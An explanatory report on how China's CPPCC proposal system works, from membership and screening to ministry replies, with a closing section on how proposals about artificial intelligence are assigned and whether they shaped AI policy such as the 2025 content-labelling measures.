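# How China's CPPCC proposal system works and how it handles proposals on artificial intelligence

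## What the CPPCC is and who can submit a proposal

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. It has a National Committee in Beijing and local committees in provinces, cities and counties. Its members come from the Chinese Communist Party, eight much smaller parties, people's organizations such as the trade union federation, the professions, ethnic minorities, religious circles, Hong Kong and Macao. The National Committee meets in full every March. One of its members' main tasks is to write proposals (提案), which are opinions or suggestions on public policy. Once the CPPCC has screened and accepted ("filed") a proposal, a ministry or other body has to deal with it and reply in writing. Recent subjects include private pensions, school bullying, farmland protection and the integration of artificial intelligence into the economy.

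The CPPCC held its first full session in September 1949, when it acted as a legislature and declared the founding of the People's Republic. It gave up its legislative role in 1954, when the National People's Congress (NPC) first met. The two bodies now hold their annual meetings at the same time each March, and the Chinese press calls these meetings the Two Sessions. The NPC makes laws, following the procedures in its *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023), the Legislation Law. The CPPCC advises and cannot pass, amend or block a law. Its members sit in on the NPC's annual meeting without a vote, and in March 2026 they discussed the government's work report, the outline of the new five-year plan and several draft laws there.

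### Advice under Party leadership

The *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), as worded in 2018, gives the CPPCC three functions, none of which includes the power to make decisions. Political consultation means discussing major policies before the authorities decide them and while they carry them out. Democratic oversight means commenting on and criticizing how state organs apply laws and policies. "Participation in and deliberation of state affairs" covers research on public problems and suggestions to Party and state organs. Proposals belong most obviously to this third function, though a proposal that complains about how a rule is enforced is also a form of oversight.

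The CPPCC works under the Communist Party's leadership, which is the first working principle in its charter. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022), the Party's regulations on political consultation, place consultation under the "centralized and unified" leadership of the Party centre, which sets its general policy. The regulations cover both consultation inside the CPPCC and the Party's direct talks with the smaller parties. The National Committee's chairman, Wang Huning, is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest leadership group. The eight smaller parties accept Communist leadership and are not an opposition. The charter's term for them is "participating parties". A proposal can therefore be quite critical of a ministry's work, but its author writes as someone helping the Party to reach its goals.

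### How members get their seats

The outgoing Standing Committee, which runs the National Committee's affairs between annual sessions, chooses the next National Committee's members; voters do not elect them. Under the charter, the outgoing Chairperson's Council (the chairperson, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general) first reviews the list of participating organizations, the number of seats, the candidates and the division into sectors. The Standing Committee then decides on these "through consultation". A term lasts five years. Members must support the Party's leadership and the socialist cause, represent the sector they sit for, and have enough social standing and ability to discuss state affairs.

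The Standing Committee can also change the membership mid-term. Xinhua's *全国政协十四届常委会第十七次会议闭幕 王沪宁主持并讲话* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the committee voted to add two members, Li Xiaohong and Xiao Pei, and made each a deputy head of a CPPCC special committee. At the same meeting it accepted three resignations, stripped one member of his seat, and confirmed earlier decisions to remove two more.

The current National Committee is the fourteenth. At the close of its annual session on 11 March 2026, 2,059 of the 2,125 members due to attend were present, according to China Information News (2026). Most members have other jobs. Reporters that day quoted the president of an opera academy, a deputy mayor of a small town in Hainan, and Xu Lijin, the head of a robotics group in Wuhu, who wanted to speed up the commercial use of AI-driven robots. Members like Xu have knowledge that ministries want,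 but they also have a stake in how the ministries respond. The charter forbids members to use their seats to pursue private interests, but it is hard to classify a proposal for faster robot adoption from the head of a robotics firm as purely expert advice or purely private interest.

### The sectors

Every member belongs to a sector (界别), the basic unit of the CPPCC's organization. Qiushi's *如何认识人民政协界别特色优势* (2026), an article in the Party's theoretical journal, counts 34 of them in the current National Committee and sorts them into four groups:

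- the Communist Party, the eight smaller parties and people without a party;
- people's organizations, such as the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the women's federation and the China Association for Science and Technology;
- fields of work and social life, such as the economy, agriculture, and culture and the arts;
- specially invited people, including those from Hong Kong and Macao.

The list of sectors changes slowly. The National Committee that took office in 1988 began with 31 sectors and soon restored a thirty-second, for the science and technology association. The next committee added a sector for the economy and gave Hong Kong and Macao separate sectors, which brought the total to 34. The total hasn't changed since, because when the present committee created a sector for the environment and resources, it put two youth organizations in one sector to make room. Members of a sector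 hold joint discussions during the March session, go on inspection tours together, and can submit a proposal in the sector's name.

### The regulations and their 2025 revision

The National Committee's Regulations on Proposal Work (提案工作条例) govern the whole procedure. The committee revised them in the summer of 2025. The Chairperson's Council approved a draft on 24 July, according to Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks CPPCC members to engage in economic consultations* (2025). The Standing Committee adopted the new version at its thirteenth session, which ended on 26 August, going by the date in Xinhua's *CPPCC National Committee concludes standing committee session* (2025).

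The CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) gives the fullest official description of the changes made under the revised regulations. The Committee on Proposals, the special committee that screens proposals and follows up on them, reworked the process from submission and screening to assignment, supervision, feedback and the use of results. It also distinguished more clearly between several labels that a proposal can earn. For example, a "key proposal" gets closer follow-up, while "outstanding proposal" is an annual award. The National Committee chose 100 outstanding proposals for 2025, about 2 percent of those on file (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). The Committee on Proposals also made more effort to merge similar proposals, so that fewer are split among several ministries, and moved submission and screening entirely online.

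That account gives an overview of the work without comparing the regulations article by article, and some of the changes may be in practice more than in wording. The closest guide to the exact form of individual rules is a provincial document, the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024). It dates from September 2024, eleven months before the national revision, and cites the national regulations as one of its bases. It binds only Guizhou, a province in southwest China.

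Guizhou defines a proposal as a written opinion or suggestion that a member, or one of the bodies that make up the CPPCC, submits to the full session or the Standing Committee through the committee that screens proposals. If the proposal passes screening, a handling unit (the department responsible for the matter) must process it and answer in writing, but can turn it down. In his report to the March 2026 session, the National Committee's vice-chairman He Baoxiang described proposals as consultative suggestions by nature.

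### The routes

The CPPCC National Committee's English-language website lists four ways to submit a proposal. Members can submit one alone or jointly. A group of members, or several groups, can submit one during the annual session. Parties and mass organizations that belong to the CPPCC can also submit proposals, as can special committees, the standing bodies that each follow a field such as education and science throughout the year. The list has no separate entry for sectors, but the National Committee's 2026 reports include them among the bodies that submit proposals.

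The provincial rules in Guizhou spell out who signs and when each route is open:

| Who submits | Who signs (Guizhou) | When (Guizhou) |
|---|---|---|
| One member | The member | All year |
| Several members jointly | All of them, with the initiator first | All year |
| A party or people's organization | The organization, with its official seal | All year |
| A special committee | The committee, with its official seal | All year |
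| A sector | The sector's convenor | All year |
| A members' group, or several groups together | The convenor | During the annual session only |

A members' group has the least time to submit proposals because it exists for discussion at the annual session, whereas a sector lasts for the whole term. Guizhou requires that everyone who signs a joint proposal do so voluntarily. The order of names also matters, because the department sends its reply to the first signatory.

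National statistics divide proposals into members' proposals and collective proposals (集体提案). Members' proposals are those that members submit individually or jointly, however many sign. Collective proposals are submitted in the name of a party, organization, sector, members' group or special committee. A joint proposal by ten scientists is therefore a members' proposal, and becomes a collective one only if the science and technology sector submits it in its own name.

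### Writing and submitting one

Guizhou's provincial drafting rules require each proposal to deal with one matter. It must be factual and concise, and contain an account of the situation, an analysis and specific suggestions. A member with views on both the copyright status of AI training data and the price of computing power would therefore write two proposals. The one-matter rule makes sense because the CPPCC must next find a department responsible for each proposal, and no department is obviously responsible for a text that covers several subjects. Specific suggestions also help, because a department can accept or reject a concrete request but can do little with a general expression of concern.

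Guizhou also tells its members to put quality before quantity. The National Committee has the same policy, and its reports repeat the slogan that proposals should be few and good.

In his report on 4 March 2026, He Baoxiang said that the Committee on Proposals collects and publishes a list of suggested topics and holds briefings for members on matters of current concern. The stated aim is to help members understand policy and choose their subjects accurately. Members can write about topics that aren't on the list, but it presumably still influences their choices. In its screening report a week later, the committee praised members for keeping close to the new five-year plan, though many would have written about the plan without prompting because it was on the agenda of both meetings that March.

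Guizhou's rules require members to submit proposals through an online platform in a set format, and the national process has been fully online since the 2025 changes. He Baoxiang still listed the "intelligent" side of proposal work among its weak points and promised to develop the system further in 2026.

Proposals for the annual session are due soon after it opens, so in practice members have to bring nearly finished texts to Beijing. The 2026 session opened on 4 March, and the deadline was 8 p.m. the next day, according to the screening report printed in the Party newspaper People's Daily, *中国人民政治协商会议第十四届全国委员会提案委员会关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026). The committee had received 5,865 proposals by then.

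A member who misses the deadline can still submit a proposal. The committee treats late submissions as "ordinary-time" proposals and screens them as they come in. Guizhou's rules encourage submissions during these months and suggest turning research reports and speeches from CPPCC meetings into proposals. Nationally, few proposals seem to come in this way. The National Committee received 5,992 proposals from the March 2025 session up to the following one, just 127 more than it received by the session deadline in 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but it leaves little doubt that most proposals come in for the March session.

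### Who uses the routes

Individual members write most proposals. The Committee on Proposals filed 5,005 at the March 2026 session, of which 4,502 (89.9 percent) came from members and 503 were collective. Members' proposals averaged about two per seat, though some members write several and others write none. Economic subjects made up 42 percent of the total, and social subjects such as education, health care and employment made up another 27 percent.

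Collective proposals come from far fewer sources. The committee filed 483 of them in the preceding year. People's Daily reports that 347 came from the central committees of the eight non-Communist parties and from the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official organization for private business. These nine bodies produced 72 percent of all collective proposals, an average of nearly 39 each. The remaining 136 came from other eligible groups, including the other people's organizations, the sectors, the members' groups and the special committees. The National Committee would like the sectors to do more, and He Baoxiang asked them to draw proposals from their inspection tours and research.

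Collective proposals make up a tenth of the total, but that share may understate their importance. A party's central committee can have research staff and provincial branches work on a proposal, which few members can do alone. In Guizhou, the province's top Party leaders personally oversee the handling of some proposals, and these come only from parties and organizations. That is a provincial rule, and the national counts don't show whether ministries treat collective and individual proposals differently.

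People outside the CPPCC cannot submit proposals themselves. A company, university laboratory or citizen with an idea about AI policy has to persuade a member or participating organization to submit it. The CPPCC wants its members to be open to such ideas, and the article in Qiushi urges them to visit business districts, industrial parks and neighbourhoods to gather material for proposals. But the member decides whether to take up an idea, and signs the resulting proposal.

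## How a proposal is screened, assigned and answered

At the closing meeting on 11 March 2026, the Committee on Proposals announced how it had screened the 5,865 proposals submitted by the deadline:

| Outcome | Number | Share | What it means for the submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 5,005 | 85.3% | A handling unit must deal with the proposal and reply in writing |
| Merged with similar proposals | 451 | 7.7% | The submitter shares in the reply to the merged proposal |
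| Passed on as "opinions and suggestions" | 409 | 7.0% | A department may read the text but owes no reply |

The numbers come from the screening report, and the last column follows Guizhou's provincial rules. There, the committee merges only proposals that already meet the standard for filing. It must tell the submitters, and the first signatory of each original becomes a first signatory of the merged proposal. Submitters therefore lose some control over the wording but keep the right to a reply. If the National Committee works the same way, about 93 percent of the proposals submitted by the deadline earned a reply, so screening is not very strict.

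### Grounds for refusal

Under Guizhou's rules, again the nearest guide to the national ones, the committee refuses to file a proposal if it:

- breaks the constitution or the law, or involves Party or state secrets;
- airs a Communist Party member's complaint about the Party's organization or appointments, or the internal problems of one of the smaller parties;
- concerns a case that is already in litigation, arbitration or administrative review, or one that disciplinary bodies are investigating;
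- accuses someone by name;
- asks for help with a personal problem of the author or a relative, or promotes a particular work or product;
- is an academic discussion, has no specific suggestions, or raises a problem that the authorities have already solved;
- falls outside the province's powers.

The committee can also refuse a proposal that breaks the drafting rules. Most of the grounds for refusal cover matters that belong to a court or another office, but some limit what members can criticize. A Party member cannot use a proposal to object to an appointment, and nobody can use one to denounce a particular official. Criticizing a ministry's policy is not a ground for refusal. The rules ban promoting products, but a company head can still ask for subsidies for a whole industry.

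When Guizhou's committee refuses a proposal, it must discuss the decision with the submitter, who can revise the text and try again or agree to withdraw it. The committee can also send the proposal to a department for reference. Something similar probably happened to the 409 texts in March 2026.

### Assignment

The committee assigns each filed proposal according to its content and the departments' official duties. When a subject crosses departmental lines, as many do, Guizhou's committee usually names a lead unit and one or more co-handling units. The lead unit has to start the discussion, the co-handling units send it their views, and the lead unit then writes a single reply. The committee can instead give the proposal to several units separately, and each replies.

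Co-handling can take up a large part of a department's work on proposals. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau counted 70 proposals from the city's CPPCC in its report on the first half of 2025, *上海市民政局关于2025年上半年市人大代表建议和政协提案办理工作的总结报告* (2025). It was a co-handling unit for 32 of them, so another department wrote the reply.

The national handover took place in Beijing on 30 March 2026, nineteen days after the session closed. According to the CPPCC National Committee (2026), the heads of the handling units attended, along with leading officials from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. Shi Taifeng, a Politburo member and CPPCC vice-chairman, told them that handling the proposals well would help the new five-year plan get off to a good start. The general office officials' presence probably mattered more than his fairly general speech, because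 their offices work for bodies that can give ministries orders, which the CPPCC cannot do.

Nearly all proposals go to the central government. State Council departments handled 4,868 of them in 2025, or 97.3 percent of the total, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). The rest went to other bodies such as the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution service), which answered 76, according to its *SPP ensures high-quality handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and proposals* (2026).

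### The reply

Departments have five months to respond, according to *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (Wiebrecht, 2024), a study of one provincial CPPCC that also describes the general procedure. If the period runs from the handover, replies to the March 2026 proposals were due at the end of August. Guizhou allows extensions for complicated or difficult proposals, but only with the committee's consent and never beyond 31 October of the same year.

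In Guizhou, the head of the handling unit must approve the reply, and the unit stamps it with its official seal. A reply is therefore the department's formal position, which may be one reason so many replies are cautious. A department that doesn't adopt a proposal must explain why.

Guizhou's rules also require the unit handling a proposal to discuss possible solutions with the submitter and ask for comments on its reply. The submitter can ask about progress and take part in the work. At the national level, the Committee on Proposals took members to the education and veterans' ministries in 2025, and the industry and transport ministries held "face-to-face" forums for them, according to the CPPCC National Committee.

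After receiving the reply, the submitter fills in a feedback form. According to Wiebrecht, the form's questions cover how far the department has advanced the proposal, its officials' attitude and the submitter's satisfaction. If the submitter is dissatisfied, Guizhou's committee asks the department to reconsider the matter and either explain further or write a new reply. The new reply can still be a refusal, and the rules provide no further appeal.

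The answers on these forms count in officials' performance evaluations, which gives officials a reason to take a proposal seriously, but also to keep its author happy by other means, such as a courteous phone call. By early June 2025, the Shanghai bureau had answered 109 proposals and local deputies' suggestions as a lead or joint unit, and had "kept for reference" 12 of them. It had received no dissatisfied feedback, so people can evidently be satisfied without getting what they asked for.

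Replies vary a good deal in substance. *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021), published in Pekingnology, a newsletter that a Xinhua employee writes in a personal capacity, translates several replies from the 2020 cycle. When CPPCC members asked the National Health Commission to let single women use assisted reproduction, the commission refused to allow egg freezing to delay childbirth, citing the medical risks, the unsettled evidence on safety and the danger of commercial abuse. The securities regulator agreed with a proposal for tougher rules on company insiders who profit from deals with their own firms, and promised to work with the legislature on amending the Company Law. According to the newsletter, replies more often than not restate existing policy, but some hint at changes to come.

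### Key and outstanding proposals

The National Committee selected 76 key proposals in the year before the March 2026 session, about 1.5 percent of those filed. Its Chairperson's Council arranges the follow-up, and the special committees divide the work. In Guizhou, a key proposal should address a problem that the authorities urgently need to solve or that the public widely cares about, and its suggestions should be feasible. Some key proposals there must also serve the CPPCC's oversight function.

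In Guizhou, follow-up on a key proposal can mean a meeting between the submitter and the handling unit, a field visit, or a summary that the committee sends to a senior leader for written comments. If the department can't solve an important problem within the year, the committee keeps tracking it. The department can still turn down a key proposal.

The Committee on Proposals chooses the year's 100 outstanding proposals by the quality of each text and the recommendations of the handling units. According to the CPPCC National Committee, the 2025 list had 68 proposals from individual members and 32 collective ones, and 46 of the 100 were also key proposals. About 6.6 percent of the collective proposals filed that year made the list, compared with 1.5 percent of members' proposals. This may be because collective proposals are better researched. But because the handling units' recommendations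 count, the list also favours proposals that ministries found useful or agreeable, so a place on it is weak evidence that a proposal changed a ministry's position.

### What the official figures count

In March 2026 He Baoxiang reported that handling units had answered 99.9 percent of the 5,061 proposals filed since the previous session. This shows that departments take the duty to answer seriously, but it doesn't measure how many proposals they adopted, because a refusal like the one on egg freezing also counts as handled.

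The State Council publishes separate figures on adoption, but they combine CPPCC proposals with the suggestions that NPC deputies send to the same departments. People's Daily (2024) reported that departments handled 12,480 suggestions and proposals for 2023, of which about 4,700 contributed to more than 2,000 policy measures. Xinhua's *China's State Council completes handling of proposals, suggestions from national lawmakers* (2025) gives a total of 13,596 for 2024, including 4,813 CPPCC proposals. A People's Daily press release, PR Newswire's *China's two sessions* (2025), reports more than 5,000 recommendations adopted that year and, again, more than 2,000 measures.

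Dividing one number by the other gives an adoption rate of roughly 37 or 38 percent in both years. This is only a rough guide, because a single proposal can contain several recommendations and the two numbers may not count the same thing. The totals also don't show how many of the 5,000 came from the CPPCC, which supplied about a third of the documents. Departments themselves decide what counts as adopted. The Shanghai bureau classed 28 of the 32 CPPCC proposals it had answered as a lead or joint unit as "solved or adopted", a rate of 87.5 percent. That higher rate could mean that CPPCC members made easier requests there, or that the bureau defined adoption generously.

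He Baoxiang's report is more informative where it names cases. He said that departments had incorporated proposals on school bullying when revising the law on public order offences, and had drawn on others while drafting the environmental code. He made a weaker claim about many other subjects, saying, for example, that proposals on integrating artificial intelligence into the economy had provided an "important reference" for developing new industries.

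The CPPCC also received 75,648 "submissions" in 2025 and adopted 17,223, or 23 percent, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026). This is not the adoption rate for proposals, because Wang Huning gave the number of proposals separately in the same speech, and it was less than a tenth of the number of submissions. CGTN doesn't define "submissions", but they are most likely reports on "social conditions and public opinion", short notes on public problems that the CPPCC collects and passes upwards. If so, "adopted" probably means that CPPCC staff used a note in their own reporting, not that a ministry acted on it. The two channels overlap a little, since the Committee on Proposals turned proposals into 450 such reports in 2025.

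### What researchers have found

There is little independent evidence of proposals' influence, and the best of it is local. In *以协商实现治理* (2021), Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie of Fudan University analysed 1,562 proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC posted on its website between May 2012 and April 2020. A Shanghai society for research on CPPCC theory sponsored the project. They sorted the proposals by subject and author, and looked separately at the 192 that won the city's award for outstanding proposals in 2015–2017. Social issues were the largest group, at 29 percent.

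Chen and Zhao's evidence of influence is a case study of waste sorting. Their sample contains twelve proposals on the subject from before 2019, six of them from 2012. In January 2019 Shanghai's people's congress passed a regulation on household waste, and Chen and Zhao found many of the members' ideas in it. Another thirteen proposals followed in 2019 and 2020, mostly on recycling and on making the new system last. This fits the view that members can keep raising a subject for years and then help to improve the policy, but it doesn't show that they caused the policy. Guangzhou had introduced its own widely noticed sorting rules in 2011, and Shanghai's officials could have learned from them without the CPPCC's help.

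The rest of the study offers less evidence about influence, because the website carried a selection of proposals and the data don't record whether departments adopted them. Chen and Zhao also conclude that individual members write weaker proposals than organizations do, but they compare figures from different periods. Members wrote 68 percent of the proposals posted over all nine years and 57 percent of the outstanding ones, which cover only three years. In those three years, by the study's own yearly figures, members wrote about half of the posted proposals, so they were slightly overrepresented among the outstanding ones.

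Wiebrecht studied the replies to proposals in Hainan, the only province that published its replies. He drew a random sample of 2,473 from 5,446 proposals submitted between 2005 and 2019. He split the sampled proposals into 9,589 suggestions, because a department can accept one part of a proposal and refuse another. Three coders graded each response on a five-point scale, from outright rejection to specific action along the lines proposed.

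About half of the responses were sympathetic but vague, promising to "strengthen" or "explore" something. In another 30 percent, the department didn't act on the suggestion, often because it had no money. About 14 percent reported or promised specific action, and only 2 percent rejected the suggestion outright. The line between vague and specific promises isn't sharp. One coder classed 5 percent of responses as specific and the other two classed 17 and 18 percent that way, though the three mostly read different responses. Specific commitments were clearly a minority in all three coders' counts.

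Wiebrecht then used regression analysis to see which proposals did better. Those that cited existing laws or gave statistics were more likely to get a specific commitment. Members of the provincial CPPCC's leadership also did better than ordinary members, but Party members had no general advantage, and professions of loyalty didn't reliably help. Academics did worse than government officials, which fits poorly with the idea that departments value expertise as such. Wiebrecht suggests that this may reflect Hainan's relatively weak universities, since fewer than half of the academics' proposals cited evidence. Showing expertise helped only after 2012.

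These are correlations, and members who know the law may also ask for things that are easier to grant. A good reply also isn't the same as a change in policy. One of the top-graded replies reported that the city had already put up the traffic lights a member wanted, but it doesn't show whether the proposal played any part in that decision.

Wiebrecht also describes a case from Guangzhou in which the chain of events is clearer. In 2017 Chen Xuejun, a member of the city's CPPCC, proposed extending home-based care services for the elderly to disabled people. The city's Party committee and government liked the idea. The CPPCC brought together the civil affairs bureau, the finance bureau and the disabled persons' federation to settle the details, and the civil affairs bureau drafted a plan that the others approved. The proposal seems to have made a difference, but the city's leaders backed it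 from early on and a bureau was willing to do the work.

The response to a proposal also depends on which department receives it. In Hainan, the departments for water, finance, agriculture and the environment were among the more receptive, especially to proposals with evidence. The police, the supervision department and the poverty alleviation office were less open to suggestions, regardless of the evidence or who made them.

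## How ministries handle proposals on artificial intelligence

China has no ministry for artificial intelligence. Several central bodies share the work, so the Committee on Proposals decides which of them should answer each AI proposal. A request for money to develop AI chips goes to officials who develop the industry, while one for stricter rules on fake videos goes mainly to those who police the internet.

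### Which body answers which proposal

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) probably answers more AI proposals than any other body, because it is responsible for chips, telecoms networks, robots and the use of AI in factories. In March 2023, the NPC approved a reorganization of the central government that gave MIIT two more responsibilities, planning high-tech industries and guiding the national high-tech zones, which had belonged to the Ministry of Science and Technology. In July 2026, MIIT was running a five-day seminar on the zones' development, according to Securities Times (2026).

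MIIT also works on AI standards and ethics. Vice-minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that China had completed nearly 200 key AI standards and that the ministry was organizing trials of AI ethics review in several cities (Beijing Daily, 2026). A member who proposes stricter ethics reviews may therefore get an answer from the same ministry that promotes the industry.

The science ministry kept responsibility for basic research, the national laboratories and the largest state research projects, so a proposal for long-term funding of new AI methods belongs with it. A proposal about bringing a finished robot to market belongs with MIIT. Many proposals cover both areas and need both ministries.

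The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, takes the lead on what AI systems put online. Article 3 of the government's "deep synthesis" rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), makes it responsible for coordinating the nationwide governance of services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. MIIT (the telecoms authority) and the police supervise these services within their own areas. A proposal on labelling AI-generated content could involve four agencies, because the cyberspace administration issued the 2025 labelling rules together with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025).

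The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, handles questions that cut across industries, such as the overall direction of "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The 2023 reorganization also created the National Data Administration, which deals with the supply and sharing of data, and put it under the NDRC's management. The data administration's head, Liu Liehong, was also in the NDRC's Party leadership group in March 2025, according to a forum record from the China Development Research Foundation (2025). In 2026 the data administration drafted and then issued a plan for building industrial datasets. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft as the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026).

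Ministries also handle AI within their own fields. The education ministry is the first-named issuer of the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), followed by the NDRC, MIIT, the science ministry and the data administration. The likely division of AI proposals, judging from these duties and joint policies, is:

| Subject of the proposal | Likely lead unit | Likely co-handling units |
|---|---|---|
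| Chips, robots, AI in factories, technical standards | MIIT | NDRC, science ministry |
| Labelling, deepfakes, harmful AI content | Cyberspace administration | MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator |
| Basic research, major state research projects | Science ministry | MIIT |
| Overall planning of "AI Plus" | NDRC | MIIT, science ministry |
| Datasets and data sharing | National Data Administration | The ministry for the industry concerned |
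| AI in schools | Education ministry | MIIT, science ministry, National Data Administration |

The wording of a proposal affects both who answers it and what they have to answer. Xu Lijin, the robotics executive from Wuhu, told China Electronics News (2025) about five obstacles to mass-producing humanoid robots. One was that robots could injure people or leak their data, and that regulation was incomplete. But he recommended only support for companies making the first machines of a new type, trial sites in places such as factories and care homes, and a shared library of data on the settings where robots work. If he put the same points into a proposal, it would most likely go to MIIT, which could answer every recommendation without mentioning safety.

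### Two local letters

Two letters from Shanghai show how officials write about AI in these procedures. One is a city department's reply to a CPPCC proposal. The other, on AI safety, is a district office's contribution to a reply to a people's congress deputy, and shows what a co-handling unit does. Central ministries also publish some of their replies, and one from MIIT or the cyberspace administration would be much better evidence of national policy.

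| | Municipal reply on farm AI | District opinion on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CPPCC proposal 0175 | People's congress suggestion 034 |
| Submitter | Zhou Wuzhong, member of the city's CPPCC | Hu Zhenquan, district deputy |
| Request | Speed up the building of an AI system for Shanghai's farming | Make Putuo district a regional model for AI and safety |
| Lead unit | City agriculture commission | District science commission |
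| Co-handling unit | City data bureau and others consulted | District data bureau, which wrote the letter |
| Date | 19 May 2026 | 2026 |
| Work already done | A long list, with figures | None listed |
| Work promised | Five general lines of work | Three general lines of work |
| Requests declined | None | None |
| Official result | "Solved or adopted" | "Solved and adopted" |

The farm letter is the Shanghai Municipal Agriculture and Rural Affairs Commission's *对市政协十四届四次会议第0175号提案的答复* (2026). It opens with praise for Zhou's analysis and then covers data, applications, companies, training and policy support. Under each heading, the commission describes what the city has already done. The city has mapped more than a million plots of farmland, covering about 147,000 hectares, and given each a code. More than 8,000 farm businesses report to a shared information network. In 2025 the city funded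 94 agricultural technology projects with 234 million yuan.

The promises come at the end and are much less specific. The commission will encourage companies to develop energy-saving smart machines, "explore" sharing farm equipment, combine more data into specialized datasets, steer banks towards lending for digital farming, and set up demonstration sites. It gives no deadlines, amounts or numbers of sites.

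The commission turns nothing down, but its letter quotes only a fragment of Zhou's proposal, about building "digital soil" out of farm data, so a reader without the original can't tell whether the commission passed over any of his requests. The "solved or adopted" label doesn't help much. The most concrete items, such as the 2025 projects, predate the city CPPCC's 2026 session, so the commission seems to count a proposal as adopted when the proposal matches what the city is already doing. If other departments do the same, adoption rates like the 87.5 percent at the Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau partly measure how well members' requests fit existing plans.

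The safety letter is the Shanghai Putuo District Data Bureau's *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的会办意见* (2026), addressed to the district science commission for use in the commission's single reply to Hu. The bureau offers to promote AI models for network and data security. It also wants to work with AI safety companies and universities on seven areas, including the security of models and AI agents, content, and compliance with ethical rules. Its suggested methods include using AI models to control other models. The bureau also offers to get more employees of AI companies into the city's reward schemes for skilled people.

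None of this has happened yet, and the bureau commits to no budget, timetable or test of success. It treats safety largely as an industry the district could attract. That suits Hu's request for a model district, but the letter places no new duty on any company. The science commission could add firmer commitments in the final reply or leave out some of the bureau's offers.

### The meetings of July 2026

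Ministries also discuss proposals in person. On 8 July 2026 the MIIT vice-minister Xiong Jijun chaired a meeting in Beijing on key suggestions and proposals about electronics and digital transformation. The subjects, according to Securities Times, were home-grown innovation in chips and algorithms, clusters of optoelectronics companies (makers of lasers, sensors and similar devices), and the digital transformation of businesses. The meeting called for support for AI chips and for developing hardware, software, standards and patents together.

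The CPPCC had handed over the year's proposals on 30 March, so MIIT probably still had replies to write when it held the meeting, and submitters could in principle have influenced them. But the published summary is one paragraph long and names no proposal or submitter. It also combines CPPCC proposals with NPC deputies' suggestions, so readers cannot tell which body any idea came from. It contains nothing about AI safety, but this is weak evidence about MIIT's priorities, because the meeting was about electronics and the ministry deals with ethics and standards elsewhere.

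Safety came up at the CPPCC's own meeting on "AI Plus" on 31 July, the current National Committee's 48th biweekly consultative meeting. At these regular meetings, a small number of members discuss one subject with officials. According to the CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026), Wang Huning presided, twelve members spoke, and officials from the NDRC, the science ministry and MIIT gave briefings and consulted with the members.

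Wang asked members to study independent innovation in AI, its use across industries, and the prevention of risks, and to make suggestions on regulation. The members who spoke called for better regulatory measures, regular risk monitoring and early warnings, and a balance between development and security. These requests are fairly general, and the official account doesn't describe any specific danger or rule that a member raised. It also doesn't list the cyberspace administration among the bodies that gave briefings, although that agency wrote many of the existing AI rules.

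The account does not link the meeting to any proposal. There may still have been a connection, because He Baoxiang's March 2026 report, printed in People's Daily, describes efforts to combine the handling of proposals with biweekly meetings. Some of the twelve speakers could have been following up their own proposals. The meeting is evidence that members and ministries discussed AI safety, but without names and proposal numbers, it does not show that a ministry acted on a proposal about it.

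### Did AI proposals change policy?

In that report, He Baoxiang credited proposals on AI, biomanufacturing and nuclear technology with providing "important reference", which is a modest claim. He used stronger words for proposals that contributed to laws, such as those on school bullying. He also named a policy document on the national carbon market that he said reflected proposals on carbon accounting.

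The lack of a general AI law in China that could incorporate the proposals may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the carbon market document isn't a law either, and the State Council had published detailed guidelines on "AI Plus" in August 2025. He could have said that AI proposals contributed to those guidelines, but he didn't. This is limited evidence, since official reports vary their verbs partly for style. But even the CPPCC, which has good reason to publicize its successes, named no AI policy that a proposal had changed.

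The proposals in He Baoxiang's report may have helped with the details of "AI Plus", the goal they supposedly informed, but they can't have been the reason for starting it. They date from the March 2025 session or later. Yan Dapeng, an NPC deputy and the chief engineer of a laser company, told China Electronics News in March 2025 that the Central Economic Work Conference had already set the task of launching "AI Plus" and fostering future industries. That conference, where the Party leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year, had met in December 2024.

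The labelling rules are an even more tempting case. During the March 2025 meetings, NPC deputies and CPPCC members called for more regulation of AI, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). Zhong Zheng, an NPC deputy and a vice-president at the appliance maker Midea, wanted better laws against fake AI content. Within days, the government announced that providers would have to label AI-generated content. It looks like a quick response, but the order of events rules that out:

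| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2022 | Three bodies issue the deep synthesis rules, which already contain labelling requirements |
| 28 February 2025 | The standards authorities issue the technical standard for labels |
| 4–10 March 2025 | The CPPCC National Committee holds its annual session |
| 14 March 2025 | Four bodies announce the labelling measures |
| 1 September 2025 | The measures and the standard take effect |

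The technical standard, GB 45438—2025, has a date on its cover that falls before the session opened, according to session dates in study materials from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025), so the authorities had already settled how the labels should work. The measures came out four days after the session closed. The CPPCC had probably not yet passed the new proposals to any ministry by then, since that step took nineteen days in 2026.

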